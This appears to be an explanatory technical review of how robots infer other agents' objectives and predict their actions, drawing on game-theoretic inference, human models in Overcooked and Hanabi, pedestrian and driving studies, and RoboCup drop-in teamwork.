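A robot can know everyone's objective and still not know what they will do. When both agents at the gap minimised the sum of their costs, any pair of speeds that added up to 1 was equally good. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) looked for such alternatives in simulations where players had to cross one another's paths in open space. With two players they found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing, and whoever went first had a slightly lower cost. With three players they found eight. In two, everyone curved round the middle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, the players crossed one after another, with one equilibrium for each possible order.

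Their robot treats the equilibrium as the hidden quantity and infers it. For three players, it starts with 50 random sets of plans and uses a game solver to refine each set until it reaches an equilibrium. At every step, the robot compares the players' actual positions with those predicted under each equilibrium and gives more weight to the equilibria that match better. It then plays its own part in the most probable equilibrium rather than averaging them, because a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right leads straight into the other player. It also doesn't experiment to learn more. Peters and colleagues note that planning for what the robot will learn later is intractable in general.

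In 100 simulations with three players, the robot predicted the others' paths better than a method that guessed an equilibrium at random. The advantage came in the middle of the ten-second forecast, when the players were getting past one another. When the robot itself took part, all three players had lower costs than with a robot that chose an equilibrium at random and stuck to it. The result was similar with five players. The robot updated each three-player equilibrium in just under 2 milliseconds, fast enough to run in real time, but a planning step with five players took 3.2 seconds on average.

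The baseline was weak, since a robot that picks one of eight equilibria and never reconsiders will usually pick a different one from everyone else. The simulation was also easier than a real pavement, because the robot knew the people's objectives and the people had already agreed on an equilibrium. A robot that did not know their objectives would have to infer both the objectives and the equilibrium from the same behaviour. For example, a driver who waits at a junction may be unusually patient, or may have an ordinary objective and be following the equilibrium in which the robot goes first.

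### What each driver thinks the other wants

Most inverse games assume that the agents know one another's objectives and only the observer has to infer them. Suppose the other agent at the gap has g = θ = 1, but wrongly believes that the robot would drive at 1.4 if it were alone. The agent solves the game with that belief, expects the robot to drive at 1.2, and drives at 0.4. If the robot assumes that the agent knows the robot's true preference, it looks for an equilibrium in which the agent drives at 0.4 and infers that θ = 1.5. It has then mistaken the effect of a false belief for a strong preference. The robot drives at 0.8 and expects the agent to stay at 0.4. But once the agent sees the robot at 0.8, its best reply is 0.6, and the robot's loss is 0.52 instead of the 0.36 it expected.

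*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes a method that lets an observer account for agents that may misjudge each other's objectives. In a level-2 game, each agent has its own objective and its own estimates of everyone else's. It solves the game these define and carries out its part of the solution. The observer tries to recover all the objectives and estimates from the same movements it would use to infer the objectives alone. With two agents, that means four sets of parameters instead of two, and with five agents, 25 instead of five.

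In one example, two cars are on a road with two lanes, each 2 metres wide. Both drivers want to be in the lane whose centre is 1 metre from the edge. The first car is already there, and the second is almost level with it in the other lane. The cars have to stay 2 metres apart. If each driver knows what the other wants, the second car changes lanes safely. But if each is wrong about what the other wants, both may drive so cautiously that neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that the drivers understand each other might conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

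Khan and colleagues ran 64 simulations in which they varied each driver's estimate of the other's target between 0.5 and 4 metres from the edge. With moderate errors, the cars could still change lanes successfully, though sometimes aggressively. Larger errors often led to deadlock, and in some intermediate cases the cars got stuck at first but later resolved the deadlock.

They then applied both kinds of inference to one of these encounters, using position readings with a typical error of 0.1 metres. Both methods were wrong about the deadlock at first. Their estimates had the drivers aiming for the middle of the road, 2 metres from the edge, and the level-2 estimate also had each driver thinking the same of the other. These early estimates may reflect little more than the starting guess, which was 2 metres for every parameter. Both methods eventually found the drivers' true targets, but only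 the level-2 method could also show that the drivers had misunderstood each other. When the second car began to change lanes, the method quickly found what its driver had believed about the first. It recovered the first driver's belief only roughly, because that belief no longer affected how anyone drove once the cars had separated.

Khan and colleagues relate the wrong start to the fitting problem's nonconvexity, which they prove holds even in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They therefore expect the problem to have several local solutions, where a search that improves its answer step by step may stop. They also prove that when agents understand the game differently, the ordinary method has a minimum error that no choice of objectives can remove. Their own method fitted such data better in simulation, but this is to be expected because its level-2 model includes the ordinary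 one as a special case and the simulated agents behaved as the level-2 model assumes. They haven't yet tested the method on human drivers, or in a robot that uses the inferred beliefs to plan.

### Telling aims from mistakes

An observer also has to assume something about how well people pursue their objectives. The noisily rational model allows for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. If someone repeats the same mistake, an observer using the noisily rational model will treat it as evidence that the person wants the result.

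To study this in general, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. They let the observer know the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left for an experiment to discover. The observer still can't work out the reward, because for any reward at all there is some planner that would turn it into the observed policy. Three explanations always fit:

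- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they are doing at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite, and picks the worst available action every time.

Scientists usually deal with such oddities by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given a program for the policy, each of the three explanations takes only a little more code, so each is about as short as an explanation can be. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is hardly longer, in which the reward is reversed and the planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best. At the gap, an agent that wants a low cost and gets it drives exactly like one that wants a high cost and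 always fails. They also cite an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the greatest loss possible.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of someone's wants and biases must be much longer than the three odd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture. The shortest program for a person's policy might work by calculating what the person wants and how they plan. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the odd ones, which would weaken the result without overturning it, because the mirror image would still be among the shortest explanations.

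A more practical reply is that nobody has to infer preferences without assumptions. People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable wish or an obvious mistake, and they suggest building a minimal set of these assumptions into machines. The dispute is then about how many assumptions a machine needs. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, a later post on the same result, guesses that a few would be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists think. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* grants that it is usually obvious what other people want, but argues that the result still matters in practice.

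Some researchers have tried to relax the assumptions gradually. One method, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies feasible reward sets when the observed agent doesn't act optimally.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

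The three odd explanations all predict the same actions, so a robot that only has to get past someone in a corridor could use any of them. A robot that helps in a kitchen also has to know what the person wants. If it concluded that a woman who keeps making tea hates tea and always fails to avoid it, it would try to help her by hiding the kettle.

Ambiguity is harmless when one action is best, or close to best, under every remaining explanation. At the gap, three explanations fitted the first observation. The table shows the speed the robot should choose under each, both if it plans for an equilibrium and if it commits to a speed and relies on the other agent to respond.

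| Other agent | Robot's speed at equilibrium | Robot's best speed if it commits first |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1, θ = 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| g = 0.8, θ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| g = 0.6, θ = 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A robot that commits first needs to know which agent it has met, whereas one that plans for an equilibrium hardly does. If the robot commits to driving at 1 and the other agent turns out to be the slow driver that ignores it, the robot's cost is 0.60, when it could have been 0.51. Without learning anything more, the robot can limit this loss by driving at 0.8, which keeps its cost within 0.02 of the best it could have achieved, whichever agent it has met.

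At Jain and colleagues' intersection, the robot has no such compromise, because crossing halfway is no better than crossing while the oncoming car may still turn left or go straight. The robot can wait until the other car's direction is clear, which is safe in both cases but takes time.

Ambiguity about another agent's objective can be harmless in one task but matter in the next. Suppose the robot at the gap keeps all three candidate objectives because they barely affected its equilibrium speed, and later has to carry something fragile at a speed of 0.2. The other agent's predicted speed is now 0.9, 0.75 or 0.6, depending on which candidate is correct.

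## Whether better predictions make a robot act better

More accurate predictions should help a robot choose better actions, but the gain depends on how large the error was and what the robot has to decide. Suppose the other agent at the gap drives at a fixed speed v, and the robot's prediction of v is off by e. The robot's best speed is 1 − v/2, so it misses that speed by e/2, which raises its cost by e²/4. Halving the error from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the cost by 0.03, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the cost by less than 0.002.

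A small prediction error can do more harm than a large one. In the loose-ball example, the robot should cover if its teammate is more than 2/3 likely to go for the ball. If the true probability is 70%, an estimate of 99% does no harm because the robot still covers. An estimate of 60% is much closer to the truth, but it makes the robot go for the ball, which lowers its expected score from 0.4 to 0.3.

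### Practising with a model of people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that expecting too much of another player does more harm in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. In their competitive example, an agent assumes its opponent will play perfectly and chooses a move that it expects to earn 3 points. The opponent makes a mistake, so the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, the agent relies on its partner to help it reach 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

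They tested the argument in a version of Overcooked with five kitchens. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained two networks to imitate the players, each on half of the recordings. One network served as a training partner for a reinforcement learning agent, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. Agents trained by self-play or in a small population scored very well with partners from their own training but far worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the first network did much better with the stand-in.

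Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the rest. In two kitchens the human model imitated people poorly, and Carroll and colleagues think this is why the agent did less well there.

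The advantage over self-play is less certain than it appears from the first p-value. Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games, many because the participants seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. When the uncooperative games were included, the difference from self-play was no longer significant (p = 0.06), but the difference from the population-trained agent remained significant.

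It's also unclear why the human model helped. An imitation of people behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it may have benefited from more varied practice. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Later results make it more plausible. Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data, did better with people than an agent trained with a similar human model. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a trial in which 25 people played with four agents in one of the same kitchens. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained to handle diverse conventions, beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Fewer than half of the situations it met (2,349 of 5,000) clearly matched a particular convention.

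A planner may need a more accurate model than a trained agent does. In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues gave a planner one of the imitations as its model of its partner. The planner played well with that imitation, but with the other one it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers had made both players choose their actions without randomness, so neither broke the loop by chance.

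### Predicting moves and playing well in Hanabi

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a larger test with the card game Hanabi. They released 3,079 games between people, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, which researchers can use to train an agent. The agent then plays 1,000 games with partners that imitate people. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts people's moves in games it hasn't seen.

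The organisers built these partners, which they call human proxies, from a private collection of about 148,000 games. They first trained a network to imitate the players, then improved it by self-play with the training loss

(1 − λ) × reinforcement-learning loss + λ × D_KL(imitation ‖ proxy).

The second term keeps the proxy close to the imitation. In two-player games, the proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and their most probable move matched the human player's 63% of the time.

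The table shows the first two-player results. The prediction loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the move a person made, so lower is better.

| Method | Uses the released games | Mean score out of 25 | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best reply to an imitation of people | Yes | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 3.52 |
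| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Imitation improved by self-play | Yes | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation only | Yes | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The imitation agent predicted human moves best but had the worst score. Its loss of 0.86 means that it typically gave the move a person made a probability of 42%, yet it scored 0 in at least half of its games. Three mistakes end a game with no points, and an agent trained on so few games soon reaches positions it has never seen. The best-reply agent typically gave the human move a probability of about 1 in 50,000, but it scored 19.41.

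The loss measures how closely an agent's own moves resemble a person's, so these figures don't show that modelling a partner is useless. The best-reply agent, which follows the method of Carroll and colleagues, practised with an imitation of people but was free to play differently itself. It scored almost twice as much as the self-play agent.

A better model of the partner also helped. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained the imitation on the larger, private collection instead of the released games, the best-reply agent's score rose from 19.41 to 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the proxies averaged when playing with copies of themselves. In three-player games it rose from 11.89 to 18.80, passing Other-Play, which uses no human data and scored 12.87. These gains may be exaggerated, because the proxies also learned from the private collection and so resembled the agent's training partner unusually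 closely.

Describing the players' conventions to an agent had mixed results. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, improved from 5.43 to 9.91 with two players but only from 14.38 to 14.62 with three. It was tested over 100 games instead of 1,000.

Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with people. Earlier evidence from real players also supports using human models. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared human experts, who had played Hanabi for over 500 hours, with two agents that used such models. Both agents were better partners for strangers than the experts were, although experts seemed to do best with one another.

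### Predicting pedestrians

In crowds, researchers have found it harder to turn better predictions into better results. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) describes experiments in which a self-balancing robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre lab floor. The researchers ran the same planner with either a constant-velocity forecast or S-GAN, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians. S-GAN can generate several possible futures, so they tested it with 1 predicted future and with 20.

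In the first of three situations, called cooperative, three people walked naturally between corners of the room. In the second, called aggressive, one person walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot. In the third, called distracted, a person turned back partway. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions.

| Situation | S-GAN, 20 futures | S-GAN, 1 future | Constant velocity |
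|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.257 | 0.357 | 0.389 |
| Aggressive | 0.276 | 0.393 | 0.334 |
| Distracted | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.462 |

With 20 predicted futures, prediction errors were 17% to 34% smaller than with constant velocity. But the robot did not keep significantly further from people or reach its goal significantly sooner. In an earlier simulation, constant velocity was the more accurate predictor, but it gave the robot no clear advantage either.

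The study could have missed a modest effect, since each predictor had only 20 runs in the cooperative situation and 10 in each of the others. Runs with smaller errors tended to be safer and faster, but the results were widely scattered. Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from how it was measured. In their tests on recorded and simulated crowds, Poddar and colleagues scored S-GAN on whichever of its predicted futures came closest to what happened. If they did the same in the lab, the 20-future version was scored on the best of 20 predictions, which the robot couldn't have picked out in advance. With a single future, S-GAN was less accurate than constant velocity in two of the three situations.

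A larger study, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), came to a similar conclusion. Pairs of people built towers of blocks around the edge of a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove among them. The researchers analysed data from 80 people, half in Michigan with a slim 24.5-kilogram robot and half in Toulouse with one weighing 227 kilograms. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still and one assumed they would move at a constant velocity. The fourth used a neural network called HST, and the fifth used CoHAN, a planner that expects people to share the work of avoiding collisions.

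Smaller prediction errors were associated with lower productivity for the people and for the whole team. People did move more smoothly, but they didn't report less discomfort or a lower workload. The simplest versions also updated their plans 50 times a second, while CoHAN updated its plans only 8 times a second, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of prediction error.

The robot that ignored people reached more goals per second than any other version, and its teams were more productive than those with HST or CoHAN. This worked because people went around it and its top speed was only 0.3 metres per second. However, people found it more uncomfortable than HST. Stratton and colleagues estimated how much each side contributed to avoiding collisions and found that people did significantly less than the robot. In Michigan, people did nothing on average to avoid it. CoHAN relied on both sides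 cooperating equally, so its model of cooperation was wrong.

Changing what a robot does with a simple forecast may help more than improving the forecast. In *Winding Through*, Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) still predicted that each person would move at constant velocity, but gave the planner a cost function that rewards progress past each person and penalises switching the side on which the robot passes. In simulations and real-world tests, robots using this planner stayed significantly further from the crowd than those using other methods, while moving at a competitive speed.

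### Matching a driver and driving well

Researchers test driving planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, they replay a recorded drive and measure how closely the planner's intended path matches what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares the two scores on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop score depends on collisions, progress, speed limits and comfort.

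| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, a hand-written rule | 38 | 77 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open, learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, based on rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, both combined | 84 | 92 |

IDM, a rule from 2000, follows the centre of the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It drove better than all the learned planners but was the worst at matching human drivers. PDM-Open, which matched them best, receives only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, so it has no information about other cars. Its small errors add up in a closed-loop test because each one takes the car to a position slightly unlike those in the training data, and the car may eventually leave the road.

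PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise without its driving getting better. It takes the path PDM-Closed chooses and uses a neural network to make the part after the first two seconds more like a human driver's. The controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives as it does with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 but the closed-loop score fell to 58.

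The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the car's own driver, so the table doesn't show whether predicting other drivers helps. Dauner and colleagues tested that separately with PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best one, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. Without the constant-velocity forecasts, its closed-loop score fell from 92 to 86. Some prediction was therefore useful, but they didn't test whether a better forecast would add more. They also describe the simulated drivers as unrealistically passive, and PDM-Closed picks its path with a scoring function much like the benchmark's own.

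### Why accuracy may not pay

Replanning corrects many errors before they matter. Poddar and colleagues' robot looked one second ahead but made a new plan every tenth of a second. At its preferred speed of 0.8 metres per second, it travelled only 8 centimetres before it could respond to a mistake.

But replanning can't undo a commitment, as when the robot at Jain and colleagues' intersection learned too late that the oncoming car was turning. It also helps little if every new plan makes the same wrong assumption. One of the planners that Carroll and colleagues tested assumed a perfect partner and replanned after every step. It still did badly with the stand-in for a person, largely because it kept expecting its partner to move faster than it did.

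As in the gap example, a prediction can also become wrong because the robot acts on it. A predictor trained on recordings in which the robot always drove at 0.8 could fit them perfectly and still fail once the robot slows to 0.2. Testing it on more recordings made at 0.8 would not reveal this.

Predicting everyone together doesn't fully solve the problem. S-GAN forecast the robot's path along with the people's, but its forecast for the people then depended on the robot taking that path. Poddar and colleagues penalized the robot for leaving the path, but they suspect that other terms in its cost function sometimes outweighed the penalty.

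The usual measure of accuracy also leaves out the direction of an error. Two forecasts can both be wrong by half a metre, one placing a pedestrian too far ahead and the other too far behind. Only the second might lead the robot to plan as if it had time to cross in front. Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with the same average error differed widely in how well they predicted how fast and how directly people walked.

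Finally, people may make up for the robot's mistakes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that self-play agents did less badly with people than with the stand-in because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. A robot's own score can therefore look good while its partners do extra work. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot drove faster.

### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

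A robot with an imperfect model of people can still notice when the model stops working. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β, the reliability parameter in the noisily rational model, as a measure of how far the robot should trust its model. If someone does something that is a poor choice according to the model, the robot lowers its estimate of β, and its forecast of where they will go covers more of the floor.

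Suppose a robot expects a person to walk to a door and at first considers two values of β equally likely. With β = 3, each step goes towards the door 95% of the time; with β = 0, steps are random. After three steps towards the door, the probability of β = 3 is 87%, and the robot predicts a 90% chance that the next step will also be towards the door. A single step in the other direction then lowers these figures to 40% and 68%, even if the robot doesn't know why the person turned round.

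In Fisac and colleagues' version, the robot considers about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations, so its confidence in the model can recover. The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a small flying robot. In one scene, the walkers went around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that updated β usually stayed further from them than robots that always trusted the model (β fixed at 10) or always distrusted it (β fixed at 0.05), and it also arrived sooner. In a scene where people walked to an unknown goal, the updating robot kept about as far from them as the other two robots did but was several seconds faster. When the model was correct, all three did about equally well. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the robot, so the test doesn't show how well updating β works around people who adapt.

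Random steps also poorly describe someone walking to an unknown goal. After 25 random steps forwards or backwards, a person is typically about 5 steps from the start, but someone walking straight ahead is 25 steps away. A low β gives that position almost no probability, so the robot has to keep updating its forecast as the person moves. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses faster hardware for this kind of inference.

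### Postponing a commitment

Sometimes a robot doesn't yet know what someone will do but can expect to find out soon. Suppose a robot has to pass a pedestrian in two moves. It starts in the middle of the path, at 0, and has to end at 1 if the pedestrian goes left and at −1 if the pedestrian goes right. The penalty for each move is the square of its sideways distance, and the robot learns the pedestrian's direction after the first move.

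If left and right are equally likely, the robot should stay in the middle and then move to the correct side, for a penalty of 1. If it first moves halfway to one side, the penalty is 0.5 when that side is right and 2.5 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. If left has a probability of 80%, the robot should first move 0.3 of the way left, which has an expected penalty of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for moving halfway left. A robot that has to choose both moves at the start can't satisfy both possibilities, so it has to stop.

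Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, apply this idea to agents that respond to one another. The robot plans a trajectory for each possible objective θ of the other agent and minimises

Σ b(θ) J(robot's trajectory for θ, other agent's trajectory for θ),

where b(θ) is its belief and J its cost. The robot's actions must be the same for every θ until a branching time, when it expects to know the answer. Each version of the other agent meanwhile plays its best reply to the corresponding trajectory. If the branching time is now, the robot gets a separate plan for each objective and has to choose one immediately. If it is the end of the plan, one sequence of actions has to work for all of them, which can make the robot very cautious.

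The method avoids the much harder calculation of how the robot's actions will change its belief, so the robot can't plan to learn sooner, for instance by edging forward to see how a pedestrian responds. The method also depends on a good estimate of the branching time. If the pedestrian's direction is still unclear after the first move in the example, the robot has to choose between its two plans without knowing which one fits. If the pedestrian's real objective isn't on the list, both plans may be wrong for what the pedestrian does.

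*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) tests a related method in simulation and on hardware. However, it takes each agent's intentions from predefined strategies and leaves uncertainty about objectives to future work.

### Planning for the worst case

Reachability analysis protects a robot without predicting which action someone will choose. It calculates every state a system could reach, given limits on things like speed and acceleration. Fisac and colleagues apply it to the robot itself, using a method called FaSTrack to calculate in advance the farthest the robot could stray from its planned path, for example in wind. The planner then treats the robot as if it filled the whole region it could stray into around each planned position.

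Fisac and colleagues still rely on probabilities for the person and reject any plan whose estimated chance of collision exceeds 1%. The robot uses the risk at a path's riskiest moment as its estimate for the whole path, so a path with two separate moments of 0.9% risk would pass, although its total risk could be 1.8%. They acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on replanning to correct it.

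A robot could instead avoid every place the person might reach, but this quickly becomes impractical. Their test area was 3.66 metres square, and they assumed a walking speed of 1 metre per second. Someone in the middle could reach any corner in 2.6 seconds, so a robot following this rule and planning further ahead than that would find no safe position on the floor, which is the freezing robot problem again.

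A less restrictive rule lets the robot move as long as it can still stop before touching anyone. A robot that drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 second and 1 metre to stop. A person walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers another metre in that time, so the robot has to start braking when they are 2 metres apart, twice the distance it would need if it were sure the person would stand still. At half the speed, 0.75 metres is enough, so the robot can pass closer to people by driving more slowly. Both distances assume that nobody moves faster than a walk. If the person might run at 3 metres per second, a robot driving at 2 metres per second has to start braking when they are 4 metres apart.

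## Teammates who have never trained together

A robot can keep a stranger safe by braking in time, without cooperating with them, but a soccer robot that joins a team of strangers has to share the ball without the agreements it has with its usual teammates. Robots from a good team should play almost as well with strangers if their team wins because they walk, kick and see well, but much worse if it wins because of shared rules and habits. Stone and colleagues suggested in 2010 that RoboCup could test this kind of ad hoc teamwork, and three of its leagues began doing so in 2013.

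### The drop-in competitions

*Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes games in a league where every team uses the same humanoid robot, the NAO. Each side had five robots, and in 2014 and 2015 the organisers aimed to draw all ten from different organisations. They announced the line-ups between half an hour and several hours before a match and told the teams not to coordinate beforehand. Each side's goalkeeper was the first of its robots to enter its own penalty area.

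Only six teams entered in 2013. The league then made the competition compulsory, and 23 teams took part in 2014 and 27 in 2015. Over the three years, 30 organisations made 56 entries and played 38 games, for a total of 510 minutes. Genter and colleagues estimated this at about 85 robot hours, assuming that all ten robots played in every game, although some never left the sideline. They knew of no larger experiment in ad hoc teamwork with real robots. Almost all the teams applied again for 2016, when entry was voluntary.

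The robots could send one another messages in a standard format, giving their own position, the ball's position and, from 2014, the role they meant to play. In 2014 the messages were compulsory but nobody checked them. In 2015 a robot could play only if it sent at least 20 messages a minute with the required fields filled in. The organisers could not check whether the contents were true.

Goals alone would have favoured robots with a fast walk or a strong kick, so human judges also scored teamwork. In 2013, three judges gave each robot up to 10 points. In 2014, a robot could earn up to 4 points for a good decision to pass and up to 3 for receiving a pass, but it lost 2 for pushing a teammate. Judges also gave each robot between −10 and 10 points per half for taking part in the game. The 2015 rules were simpler, and the judges' scores counted twice as much as the results of the games. Most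 judges came from the competing teams, and they were often unsure when to award points. Genter and colleagues regard the scores as only a rough measure of how good a teammate each robot was.

Most players in 2014 went for the ball if it was close or nobody else was going for it, and otherwise took a supporting position. In 2015, 23 teams described their strategies. Seven used their normal software with small changes, and eight wrote special behaviour for the competition, which generally did better. Five just looked for the ball and kicked it towards the goal, and three stayed in their own half. Hardly any robot tried to pass in any of the three years. Methods like PLASTIC would have been hard to use because there were no practice games for learning about teammates.

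### How much skill carried over

Researchers can check whether skill carries over by comparing each team's rank in the main competition with its rank in the drop-in games. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

*The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) also covers two simulated leagues, where each team contributed two players. After the event, the researchers replayed the challenges with the teams' released programs, for 630 games in the 3D league and 4,200 in the 2D league. The last two figures in the table can be calculated from the published ranks by giving tied teams the average rank.

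| League and year | Teams compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NAO robots, 2013 | 6 | 0.73 |
| NAO robots, 2014 | 20 | 0.30 |
| NAO robots, 2015 | 19 | 0.36 |
| 3D simulation, 2013 (replayed) | 10 | 0.58 |
| 2D simulation, 2013 (replayed) | 9 | 0.02 |

The low figures for 2014 and 2015 may understate how much skill with NAO robots carried over. The league champion finished only ninth in the drop-in competition in both years, but each robot was scheduled to play just six to eight games, and chance can hide a real relationship in so few. In the 3D league, the correlation was 0.17 for the four games at the event and 0.58 for the 630 replayed games. In the 2D league, the team that came last at the event came third in the replays.

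Attendance also affected the ranks. Genter and colleagues name two teams from the main competition, UChile and SPQR, that did not field an active robot in some of their 2014 drop-in games. Without these two, the 2014 correlation rises to about 0.55. The judges placed the champion second in 2014 and fifth in 2015. Its overall ranks were lower because the teams it joined did poorly, which may have been bad luck.

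The 2D league is stronger evidence that skill at ordinary soccer can fail to carry over to drop-in games. WrightEagle was the best of the nine teams at ordinary soccer and beat UT Austin Villa, the team of MacAlpine and colleagues, by an average of 6.5 goals. In the replayed drop-in games, the sides its players were on lost by an average of 6.2 goals, the worst result of any team. The difference is far too large to be chance, but MacAlpine and colleagues don't explain it. Among the other eight teams, the correlation between ordinary and drop-in results is about 0.45.

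MacAlpine and colleagues also tried several versions of their own player in the 3D league. The standard version went for the ball when it was closest and otherwise waited two metres behind it, and its teams won by an average of 0.78 goals. The margin fell to 0.57 when the player followed the role-assignment system that UT Austin Villa's players use among themselves. In the 2D league the same system seemed to help slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance.

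The best version of UT Austin Villa's player in 3D only dribbled and never kicked the ball. Its teams won by an average of 1.37 goals. UT Austin Villa had won the league in 2011 and 2012, so its player was probably more skilled than most of its teammates, and kicking risked giving the ball to one of them. A judge who rewards passing would have given this player a lower score, even though dribbling without kicking helped its team most.

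### The all-star matches

In 2014 and 2015 the organisers also put the five best drop-in players in one team and had them play the league champion. In 2014 they lost 4–2 to rUNSWift. That was a good result, because rUNSWift had scored 42 goals and conceded only one in its seven main-competition matches against teams that had trained together. HTWK scored that one goal in the final, which it lost 5–1.

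The 2015 all-stars lost 5–0 to the same champion, now called UNSW Australia, although four of the five players came from the same organisations as the year before. Several players would go for the ball at once, and none seemed to hold a position in attack or defence. Genter and colleagues suggest that the teams may have programmed their players to be wary of teammates, and that the players couldn't adapt to better ones.

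The loose-ball example shows how this could happen. A robot should cover the space behind if its teammate is more than 2/3 likely to play the ball. Suppose that in ordinary drop-in games, only half the robots that announce they are going for the ball then play it. The robot should then go for the ball itself. But if an all-star teammate plays the ball 95% of the times it says it will, going earns an average of only 0.05, while covering earns 0.9. A robot with a fixed rule will keep going for the ball. One that learns can also be slow to change. If it gives its past experience the weight of ten announcements, five of them followed through, its teammate must follow through on six more in a row before the robot's estimate passes 2/3.

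But the teams trusted their teammates' messages more in 2015 than in 2014. All four returning organisations now used them, whereas in 2014 HTWK and Berlin United had discarded most of them and Nao Devils had discarded them all. The fifth player, from NTU RoboPAL, ignored messages and just found the ball and kicked it, which could by itself account for some of the crowding. The all-stars may also have been weaker players than the champion's, in which case they would have lost even with perfect teamwork.

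A single match can't separate these explanations, partly because skill, trust and adaptation depend on one another. A robot should rely on a teammate only if the teammate is good enough, and it has to watch the teammate play to find that out. The organisers could have tested whether distrust was the main cause of the crowding by having the same five robots play the champion again with instructions to believe one another's messages. If the crowding had continued, they could have ruled that out.

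### Reliability and capability

Everyone in a drop-in team wants to win, so a robot gains little by working out its teammates' goals. It needs to know whether they will do what they announce. A teammate may intend to play the ball but have lost track of its own position on the field, or be too slow to get there. In both cases, the robot should go for the ball itself.

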